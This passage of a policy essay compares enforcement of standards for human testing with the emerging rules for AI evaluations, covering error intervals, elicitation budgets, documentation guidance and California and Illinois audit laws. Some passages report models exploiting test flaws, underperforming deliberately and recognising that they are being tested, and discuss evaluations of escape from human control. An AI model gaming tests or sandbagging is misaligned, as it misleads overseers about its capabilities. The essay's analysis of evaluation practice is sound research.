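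Despite these disputes, the law changed practice beyond New York. The College Board and the organization behind the ACT, the other main college admissions test, adopted nationwide disclosure policies. In 1981, disclosure helped Daniel Lowen, a Florida high school student, show that the official answer to a geometry question on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, was wrong. The question asked how many faces would remain if someone glued a triangular pyramid to one side of a square-based pyramid. The official answer was seven, the total of five and four faces minus the two glued together. Lowen built a model and found that two pairs of the remaining faces lay in the same plane, so each pair formed a single face and the correct answer was five. The correction raised the scores of about 240,000 students.

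Disclosure is good at finding mistakes like this because it lets thousands of motivated people check the questions at no cost to the state. It is much less useful for judging whether scores predict success at college. New York's law requires publishers to release their studies of this, but most students can't evaluate a correlation the way they can check an answer. The law covers only admissions tests that candidates pay for, not state graduation exams or hiring tests.

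### The proposal for a monitoring body

Specialists could evaluate the studies if they had access to them and a reason to do the work. In 1990 the foundation-funded National Commission on Testing and Public Policy called for more public accountability. It complained that people who take tests have less consumer protection than people who buy a toaster. It also argued that much of what is uncovered in lawsuits, the usual way to challenge an important test, is kept from the public. Often only expert witnesses can see the questions, and they testify about them in secret.

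Madaus, who had been the commission's executive director, and his colleagues described in 1993 and 1997 how a permanent monitor might work. It would bring together experts from several fields and representatives of test users, with a standing technical panel. The monitor would judge testing programs by the Standards and other criteria, taking into account how each program used its scores. It would publish its findings, sponsor research and train educators, but it would not license or endorse tests. Madaus wanted it to help developers improve their work and to rely mainly on bad publicity to pressure those who refused.

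The proposal received its most careful examination from a committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies. Congress had asked the council how to keep schools from misusing tests in decisions about promotion, graduation and placement in classes. In National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), the committee called professional standards and lawsuits important but inadequate. It thought a monitor could identify seriously flawed tests but raised some difficulties:

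- Experts disagree about many testing practices, so two panels might judge the same program differently.
- The monitor could not make a publisher or a school district submit a test.
- Politicians under pressure to introduce a test could ignore a bad review.

The committee answered the last two objections by arguing that if the monitor earned a reputation for fairness, buyers might ask why a test had no review, and people suing over a test could use an unfavorable review as evidence. The Dutch committee COTAN has gained influence in roughly this way, because buyers ask for its ratings. But its ratings had been public for decades, and a new American monitor would have had to last long enough for people to care about its reviews.

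Madaus got a smaller version of his monitor in 1998, when the National Board on Educational Testing and Public Policy began work at Boston College with start-up money from the Ford Foundation. The board published research on testing policy, including the 2003 report on scoring errors, but it could not demand a company's documents. The report therefore depended largely on cases that journalists, parents and officials had already made public. The board seems to have stopped publishing in the mid-2000s. Foundation grants had kept it independent of the testing companies but gave it no permanent income, and no law required anyone to replace the board.

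### Forums, labels and federal rules

*High Stakes* compared the monitor with three alternatives. The mildest was a series of public forums in which parents, officials and test developers would discuss questions such as how much error a school should accept when it uses scores to hold children back. Texas power companies had tried something similar, bringing random samples of residents together for a weekend to learn about energy. Participants left more willing to pay for renewable sources. Forums could help a state choose between more wrongful failures and more wrongful passes, a choice the Standards leave open. They could not punish anyone, and *High Stakes* favored combining them with a body that could.

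Labels would have gone further by requiring a school system to tell parents, in plain language, what a test was for and how it would use the scores. It would also have had to tell them whether anyone had validated the test for that purpose, how closely the test matched what schools taught, and where they could question a decision. The idea came partly from food labels, which had helped shoppers choose and led some manufacturers to improve their products.

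Chicago shows why the committee wanted parents to have this information. The publisher of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a widely used school test, told administrators in its guide not to hold a child back based on a score alone. Chicago's schools used the test in their promotion policy anyway. The National Research Council observed that publishers can do little about such misuse, because a district that one publisher turns away can buy a test from another. A mandatory label would at least have made the district tell parents that it was ignoring the publisher's advice. It would also have protected careful publishers from competitors who made bigger promises, since everyone would have to report the same facts.

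A label works only if its information is correct and the reader can act on it. The committee warned that districts might disclose selectively unless a neutral expert body checked their statements. It also doubted that labels would do much for poor parents with little political influence. A label would not have revealed the wrong answer key in Minnesota.

Federal rules were the strongest option. The Department of Education could require every large-scale test in a state that took Title I money to comply with the Standards, including tests chosen by school districts. It could also use the Standards in civil rights cases to decide whether a test with unequal results was educationally necessary. That would have given students something closer to the protection job applicants had. But in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private parties could not sue under the disparate-impact regulations, which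 removed much of the pressure on schools.

Cutting off money is also an awkward penalty. The committee recalled a federal program that gave states grants if they stopped locking up minors for offenses such as underage drinking. States that refused the money did not have to comply, so the agency had little reason to be strict if it wanted them to stay in the program. Education officials would face the same problem if they tried to punish a state for a bad test.

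The committee concluded that schools would need several of the four options together, but it did not recommend any of them and called for more research on their effects. In its final chapter, the National Research Council gave firmer advice on school practice, recommending that schools not make a major decision about a student automatically on a single score, and that every high-stakes testing program include an evaluation of its effects. The caution about enforcement reflected how little evidence there was on how well any option would work for tests, but it left Congress without a specific proposal to adopt.

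### Two attempts in Congress

In 1994, Congress created an overseer, the National Education Standards and Improvement Council, whose tasks included certifying state tests. Conservatives feared that it would become a national school board. President Clinton never appointed its members, and Congress abolished it in 1996.

Lee Cronbach, who had chaired the 1954 committee on test standards, doubted from the beginning that the council could do this job. In *A Valedictory*, he explained that the Standards assume a developer will finish its research before it sells the test. States were introducing new kinds of tests to meet politicians' deadlines, and he expected the documentation to arrive about two years after the scores began affecting students. He also did not think the profession could protect the public by itself. In the 1980s the Department of Education had ranked states by the average SAT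 scores of students who chose to take the test, which was misleading because far more students took it in some states than in others. Specialists objected for years, but the department kept publishing the rankings. In Cronbach's experience, a testing program usually got a thorough review only after a political fight or a public relations disaster.

Paul Wellstone, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, made the next attempt in 2001, while Congress was considering President Bush's plan for annual testing in reading and mathematics. The Congressional Record lists his bill, S. 460, as a measure "to provide for fairness and accuracy in high stakes educational decisions for students." He also tried to add the proposal, which APA had supported in letters, to the main education bill. AERA, APA and NCME later told a court that Congress never enacted the proposal's requirement that states comply with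 the Standards.

Some of Wellstone's other ideas did better. The Senate voted 50–47 for an amendment requiring states to use several kinds of tests, such as essays and classroom work, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. In debate on June 5, supporters argued that good tests should also follow a student's progress over time (Congressional Record, 2001). FairTest's *Bush's National Testing Plan Nears Passage* reported that Wellstone won support for requiring states to show that their exams met standards developed by national testing experts. States would also have to show that each exam was of "adequate technical quality" for every purpose the law required.

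The final law, the No Child Left Behind Act, contained similar language, although it referred to professional standards without naming a particular book. The narrower coverage was a greater loss, because the requirement applied only to the tests that states used to hold schools accountable. A district could still buy a different test and use it alone to decide which children to hold back, the kind of decision Wellstone's bill had addressed.

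When the report on scoring errors came out in 2003, a few critics again called for federal oversight of the testing industry. Education Secretary Rod Paige told The New York Times that this was for Congress to decide, and Congress did not create an overseer.

### Gaps in enforcement

The table matches each main gap in American enforcement with a case and the closest remedy tried or proposed. In the 1977 South Carolina case, a federal court let the state use fixed cut scores on a teachers' exam to certify teachers, although the exam's developer, Educational Testing Service, had told the court that this was an improper use.

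| Gap | Case | Closest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No inspector | A parent found Minnesota's scoring error after the company and the state had missed it | Madaus's monitoring body |
| Action only after harm | New York City teachers won damages over an exam that the state had used for two decades | Review by outside experts, as the Department of Education does for state school tests |
| No claim without a legal hook | Louisiana parents lost their constitutional challenge to a test for promotion to the next grade | A federal requirement that protects all students, as Wellstone proposed |
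| Misuse by test users | South Carolina used cut scores against the developer's advice | Labels that tell the public what a test is valid for |
| Evidence held by the developer | The medical colleges' association used an injunction to keep its admissions test secret | New York's disclosure law |
| Outdated editions fixed in law | The federal rule on ability-to-benefit tests still cites the 1999 edition | A law that refers to current professional standards without naming an edition |
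| Dependence on those regulated | The 1954 committee dropped its criticism of Gordon Allport's questionnaire after he complained | A monitor with money from outside the testing industry |

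## Which testing requirements can be applied to AI evaluations

Machine learning has no widely adopted rules for developing and validating benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, suggest the 2014 edition of the Standards as a possible blueprint for such rules, though they oppose giving AI systems tests designed for people. Several of the Standards' requirements would need little change, because they concern the evidence behind a decision, whether it is about an electrician or an AI model. Others rely on facts about human test takers that don't hold for models.

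### A stated use and evidence for it

The easiest rule to carry over is that a developer should state each interpretation and use of the scores. Suppose a model completes 60% of the tasks on a hacking test. Someone might take this to mean that the model could help a criminal, that it hacks better than last year's model, or that its safeguards are too weak. Each claim needs a different test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators to specify whether they are measuring what a model can do, comparing models or testing safeguards.

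The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit that AI companies support, points out that software for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays does one task, but nobody can specify in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. That is a good reason not to demand a list of every use. But the rule only requires evidence for claims that someone makes, so a company that cites a score as proof that a model is safe to release would still have to explain how the score supports that claim.

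Evidence of validity is harder to find. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then recorded what each paper said about its benchmark:

- 78% defined what the benchmark measured, but almost half of these definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness."
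- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53% presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

The 53% is generous, because an argument that the tasks looked realistic could count as evidence. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out tests that companies released without publishing them at a conference, so it can't show whether companies validate their dangerous-capability tests any better.

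Some problems with AI benchmarks would be familiar to developers of licensing exams. AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made from its questions would therefore provide little evidence of how a model handles larger numbers. Sühr and colleagues cite MMLU, a knowledge benchmark with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A simple average counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry, although law is not obviously a better sign of general ability.

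*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes one of several frameworks that researchers have proposed for finding such problems. The framework, from 2025, separates a broad concept, a precise version of it, the test and the resulting scores. For a hacking test, the broad concept might be "cyber ability" and the precise version "breaking into a company network without human help." Experts can then check whether the tasks cover the precise version before anyone debates the score.

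Salaudeen and colleagues proposed another framework the same year. It starts from the claim someone wants to make and uses five types of validity to judge the evidence for it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies three of the five to tests of whether AI systems might escape human control. It leaves out consequential validity, which was outside its scope, and criterion validity, because no established measure exists to compare the scores with. A licensing board can compare exam scores with later wiring faults, but validating a loss-of-control test that way would mean waiting for an AI disaster.

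Researchers can look for weaker evidence in the meantime. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends checking whether benchmarks for the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, give similar results and whether those results can be distinguished from those for other abilities. Agreement alone proves little because, as Sühr and colleagues warn, it may result from larger models with more training scoring higher on all the benchmarks.

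Evidence of how a test taker reaches an answer is much easier to collect from a model than from a person. Evaluators can save every command a model runs and read the record afterward, whereas publishers of human tests have seldom supplied such evidence.

### An error estimate for 200 dangerous tasks

Suppose an AI developer has promised to add stronger safeguards if a model can pass 65% of a certain kind of dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated company network. The model attempts 200 of these tasks once each and passes 120, or 60%. The standard error is:

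√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points

For a score of 60%, the formula that matched the judges' figures for New York's police exam gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. The 65% threshold lies inside this interval, so the test does not settle whether the model has reached it. If the score stayed at 60%, the developer would need about 370 tasks to bring the top of the interval below the threshold.

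The calculation treats the 200 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Suppose the model would always pass the same 120 tasks and fail the other 80. Repeating the test would give 60% every time, but the 3.5-point error would still apply to predictions about other tasks. The developer should care about the wider set, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the test.

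NIST tried its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark questions, but not when NIST estimated their accuracy on the wider set of questions. Repeating each task reduces the error that comes from a model's inconsistency, but it can't make up for having too few tasks.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow. Only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling for any of their tasks. If the developer chose the 200 tasks because they were easy to grade, the formula would not account for any difference between those tasks and the attacks the developer was worried about.

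### What happens when better elicitation raises the score

The evaluators now give the same model better tools and a larger computing budget, and it passes 144 of the 200 tasks, or 72%. The new interval is about 66% to 78%, entirely above the threshold. The first interval covered only sampling error, so it didn't account for a setup that held the model back. A larger test with that setup would have been more misleading, because a score of 60% on 2,000 tasks would have had a narrower interval, about 58% to 62%.

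A model's benchmark score can rise by about 12 points when it is allowed to use more tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, almost doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points.

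The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. Even so, the contrast between benchmarks shows why a standard that set the same budget for every evaluation would work badly. The same budget might be wasteful for programming and far too low for mathematics. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which would let readers see whether a model was still improving when it reached the limit.

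Comparable conditions mean something different in a test for dangerous abilities than in an electrician exam. On the electrician exam, giving one candidate ten times as long as the others would be unfair. A test for dangerous abilities has to measure what the model can do with the resources an attacker might have, so evaluators may need a different setup for each model.

Grading can still be uniform. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* for outside evaluators in July 2026. The paper advises grading every model's answers the same way, but adapting prompts and settings to each model when the aim is to find its full ability.

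Evaluators can also push a score too high. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they were not. Such feedback is realistic for a hacking test, because an attacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked, but less realistic for someone asking a model a question they can't check.

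Another risk is tuning the setup on the same tasks that produce the final score. The network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. If the developer held back 50 of its 200 tasks and the model passed 36 of them, the score would still be 72%, but the interval would be about 60% to 84%, which would again include the threshold. Separating tuning from testing therefore requires more tasks to keep the score as precise, and tasks are expensive when experts have to write them.

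Some successes may not be genuine either. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. If 20 of the 144 successes in the example came from finding an answer file, the corrected score would be 62%.

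A report on the 200 tasks should therefore disclose:

- how the evaluators chose the tasks, and the interval around each score
- the tools, budget and number of attempts in both setups
- whether the score was still rising at the largest budget
- which tasks the evaluators used for tuning
- how many successes they rejected, and how many failures were refusals to try

The developer also has to explain which setup its 65% threshold assumes. Otherwise it could dismiss the 72% score as the result of unusually generous conditions. The developer could also promise in advance to add safeguards whenever the top of the interval reaches the threshold. Under that rule, the first result would have been enough to require them. The rule would still fail if a very weak setup had produced a score of 50%.

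### Keeping the tasks secret

Test security matters at least as much for AI as for people. A question that appears online can enter the training data of many later models, sometimes without their developers knowing. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind than on the originals, probably because they had already seen some of the originals or their answers.

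In July 2026 NIST started the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a program that tests volunteered models on data their developers cannot see. Its first three tasks involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the program does not yet address dangerous capabilities.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish each question, response and score whenever this is legal and ethical, because a total score can hide faulty questions. To show that this is practical, the paper presents a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

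New York's disclosure law addressed the same conflict, and AI evaluators could borrow part of its compromise. They could publish questions they no longer use and let independent reviewers inspect the rest in private. Tasks about weapons or hacking might have to stay secret permanently if they would help an attacker.

### What the network and OpenAI want evaluators to document

The documentation rules in the Standards apply well to AI evaluations, and much of the recent guidance covers similar topics. The network builds on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices. The table compares its advice with OpenAI's playbook.

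| Subject | The network | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The objective, and a precise definition of what the test measures | The type of claim, and enough detail about the tasks to show what they test |
| System | Model version, provider, settings, and whether safeguards were on | Model, reasoning setting, tools, surrounding software and safeguards |
| Elicitation | Settings tried and rejected, with reasons | Methods used, and how closely the setup matches the claim |
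| Budget | Reasoning effort and number of attempts | Tokens, attempts, time and cost, including cost per success where relevant |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals | Not on the list of required details |
| Distortions | Cheating, leaked questions, faulty model hosting and signs that the model recognized the test | Cheating, leaked questions, refusals and deliberate underperformance, with their effect on the score |
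| Records | Full logs of the model's and grader's work, which evaluators should keep | Not on the list of required details |

The network's paper is stronger on statistics and records, but it covers existing automated tests and leaves out attacks on safeguards, the interpretation of results, and tests of AI agents, which work through long tasks with tools. The playbook covers agents and safeguards, so it fits the 200 hacking tasks better. But an evaluator could follow the playbook exactly and still report the 60% result without its interval of 53% to 67%.

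OpenAI also has an interest in how outsiders test its models. It asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent, because customers are likely to use the models that way. This can prevent evaluators from underestimating a model, but it gives OpenAI some influence over the test setup. OpenAI also allows evaluators to leave out details for security or confidentiality, but doesn't say who should decide when that is justified.

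*Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds that recommendations in the literature focus on reporting far more than on how evaluators run tests. But full disclosure cannot correct a badly run test, because a company could describe a weak setup in complete detail and still have a score that is far too low.

### Limits on use when the model keeps changing

A warning against unsupported uses of a score is as important for a model evaluation as for a licensing exam. A low score on the hacking tasks would not show that the model is safe in a hospital, or that it would refuse to help a criminal. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a finished product usually has safeguards the underlying model lacks, so the two need different tests.

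AI scores also go out of date faster. An electrician who passes an exam will know roughly the same things a month later, but a developer can update a model or connect it to new tools at any time. The network warns that the same model can have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it. A report should therefore state which version and setup the score applies to, and which changes require a new test. COTAN's 20-year limit on reference scores would be far too long for an AI model.

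OpenAI reports that in one experiment, outside testers found that about half of GPT-5.5's responses showed signs that the model recognized the test. Its behavior in that experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how it acts in ordinary use.

### The dispute over psychometrics

Sühr and colleagues compare giving an AI model a human psychological test to attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test developers calibrate a human test on a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, but AI models have no natural population. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population, since its answers can change with the role a prompt gives it.

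The technical objection concerns measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in different groups. A simple model of an answer to one question is:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + random error

A question's loading is how strongly the trait affects the answer. If extraversion strongly affects people's answers to a question but has no effect on a model's, the same score means different things for people and the model. A model can get an average personality score by choosing the same option every time, because personality tests word some questions so that agreeing indicates less of the trait. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that standard validation methods rely on meaningful differences between individuals in a human sample.

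This objection rules out reading a model's personality score as if it came from a person. It also makes reliability coefficients less informative, since an evaluator could raise one by adding very weak models to the sample. But it does not affect the 3.5-point error in the hacking example, which comes from the sample of tasks and can be calculated without other models.

Supporters of psychometrics reply that they want to borrow its methods, not its questionnaires. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) already made this distinction and called for new tests of abilities specific to AI. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* proposes adaptive testing, in which evaluators estimate how informative each question is and choose questions to suit each model.

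Adaptive tests often use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers from the same set of answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies it to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The researchers could predict a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions, and could sometimes tell when someone had changed a model without announcing it. A regulator could therefore check with little effort whether a company was still offering the model that evaluators had tested, which would help enforce limits on use.

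Item response theory is less dependable when it is fitted to data from only a few models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Traditional software could not always handle very large benchmarks, and faster alternatives could rank models unreliably when the sample of models was small or had an unusual spread of abilities. A new frontier model is particularly hard to assess because it may be more capable than every model in the sample.

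AI evaluators also have options that are unavailable when testing people. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can reorder the answers to a question and give it to the same model again, or train several models on the same material before comparing them.

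## Who sets and enforces the rules for AI evaluations now

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Illinois's law will require the same, plus a yearly audit. Neither law requires developers to report the margin of error around a score or the computing budget behind it. Detailed advice on how to test a model is mostly voluntary and comes from bodies that cannot penalize anyone for ignoring it.

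### Standards bodies with no power over developers

NIST does not plan to issue its own standard for AI testing. In March 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts," preliminary texts that it will hand over to private standards committees. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes the route for one of them:

1. NIST collects comments on an outline, writes a full draft and invites comments on that too.
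2. It submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
3. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the draft to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC.
4. If SC 42 accepts the project, its members settle the text by consensus.

NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor after it hands its draft to SC 42, which could change the draft substantially or never take it up. By contrast, the Joint Committee behind the 1999 test standards took thousands of pages of comments but kept the final say over the text.

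Much of the planned content would be familiar to a test developer. NIST intends to define validity, reliability and measurement error, and to distinguish verification from validation, which people often confuse. If a hospital orders software that summarizes patient records, verification checks whether the software meets the specifications the hospital gave the supplier. Validation checks whether it suits the hospital's actual use, which the supplier can't judge without knowing how the doctors work.

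NIST does not intend to recommend specific methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. The 1954 committee had the same worry but still listed the evidence a test manual should contain. A standard as general as the one NIST describes could help an evaluator plan the 200 hacking tasks in the earlier example, but it probably wouldn't require the evaluator to report the interval around a score of 60%.

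Someone would still have to turn such a framework into questions that an assessor can answer. The Appia Foundation started in 2026 to do this. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that runs shared technology projects, hosts it. OpenAI, which helped found Appia, says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that the foundation will turn international standards and existing frameworks into criteria for outside assessors. The criteria will be modular, so a company that builds an app on another company's model should be able to reuse the evidence about that model.

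COTAN's criteria serve a similar purpose for Dutch tests, but Appia's founders include a company whose models assessors may judge by Appia's criteria, and COTAN's founders included no such company. Appia's founder, OpenAI, also takes part in SC 42 and helped found the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes advice on frontier safety. OpenAI can therefore influence the advice, the international standard and the assessment criteria. The Joint Committee has a similar conflict of interest because it includes experts from testing companies.

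### California's duty to publish a plan and follow it

Legislatures have imposed duties without waiting for these committees. The table compares six laws.

| Law | Who must act | Evidence due | Who checks | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
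| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above the same thresholds | Much the same, plus an annual audit | Independent auditor; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per further violation | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Qualifications and methods of auditors who seek official designation | The agency | Suspension or loss of designation | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
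| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration details and a report to each client | The agency | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | January 1, 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | A feasibility study | The legislature | None | July 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most capable | Technical documentation, evaluations, incident reports | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |

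Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described it as a new baseline for transparency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

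The developer decides what its framework promises. Suppose it commits to stronger safeguards if a model passes 65% of the 200 hacking tasks. It could give the model poor tools, get 60%, publish that result and keep its promise without adding the safeguards. SB 53 sets no minimum for elicitation or the number of tasks.

A developer that also ran a better test and got 72% would have more trouble leaving that result out. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A dispute over the 60% figure could therefore depend on whether a reasonable developer would have relied on the weaker test. Expert witnesses could use a professional standard to answer that question, as they used the Standards to attack or defend employers' validation studies.

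SB 53 also requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices." This is much weaker than incorporation by reference, because the developer only has to describe its approach and then follow it. The law doesn't tie developers to an outdated edition of a standard, but it penalizes them for failing to do what they said they would, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

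This approach is called "trust but verify," which is also the title of a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law (Ziosi, 2026). Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. SB 53 is clearer about the companies' role than the government's. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, usually every three months, but nothing in the law authorizes the office to inspect the developer or rerun its tests. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models.

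The people who could provide them often move between governments and companies. Of those who contributed to or advised on the study, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the Office of Emergency Services.

### Illinois's annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety act on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate frontier developers in this way, after California and New York. The law firm Skadden notes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the act's audit requirement goes significantly further than the other two states' laws. From January 1, 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and contains no safety evidence. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

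Starting a year later, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor annually. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may restrict note-taking or make the auditor read on company premises. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the auditor reached its findings. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

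Such an auditor could establish that the developer ran all 200 hacking tasks and applied the 65% threshold as promised. Under the act, the auditor judges compliance and does not have to validate the test, for example by checking whether 65% is a sensible threshold or whether the tasks resemble real attacks. The audit also covers the act's ban on misleading statements, so an auditor who found the 72% result in the company's files and only the 60% result in its public report would have good grounds to object. If the company had run only the weak test and described it honestly, the auditor might have nothing to report.

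Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Federal education law uses a similar phrase for school tests, and it works there because the testing profession had already agreed on a book of standards that officials could consult. Financial auditors also have such a book, but auditors of AI evaluations have to choose among draft practices, company playbooks and methods from other fields, so two competent auditors could apply quite different requirements.

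The act has reasonable protections against an auditor with a stake in the result. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing in the act stops it from hiring a more lenient firm the following year. Organizations that accredit licensing and certification exams face similar pressure to be lenient from the programs that pay them.

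Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states. This is persuasive for published frameworks, but a national standard for audits would come from Illinois alone. Illinois will let developers comply with equivalent federal rules instead, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

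The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York City's teachers were awarded about $1.8 billion, which is 600 times the most Illinois can collect for a repeat violation, although a developer could commit several. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. Most of the important testing cases began with a job applicant, a worker or a student.

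### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois by regulating auditors without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, creates an official designation for "independent verification organizations," outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for the designation by 2028. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

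The legislature removed two stronger provisions before passing the law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes the earlier versions. One would have created a commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. An older one would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

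This is close to how judges have treated professional standards for tests. A presumption of reasonable care would have given developers a much stronger reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to them. Under the weaker rule, a developer gains less from a lenient audit and may not bother to get one.

AB 1405, signed the same day, will ban unregistered auditors from conducting certain AI audits starting January 1, 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. They must keep records for ten years and describe in their reports any gaps in the evidence and anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess.

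Auditors also have to explain to the state the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. This requirement would fit the Standards, but it doesn't apply to auditors that make no such claims. Licensed accountants are partially exempt because their profession already has enforceable rules on independence and competence. But those rules come from financial work, and an accountant can meet them without having tested a model. The accountant's duty to be competent for a particular job would have to make up for that missing experience.

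The registry may not cover the evaluations that matter most. Both new California laws define a "covered" audit as one that checks a company's internal controls for compliance with state law. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 shows that the term once also included assessments under an advanced safety standard. A group that tests a model's hacking ability without checking legal compliance probably wouldn't need to register.

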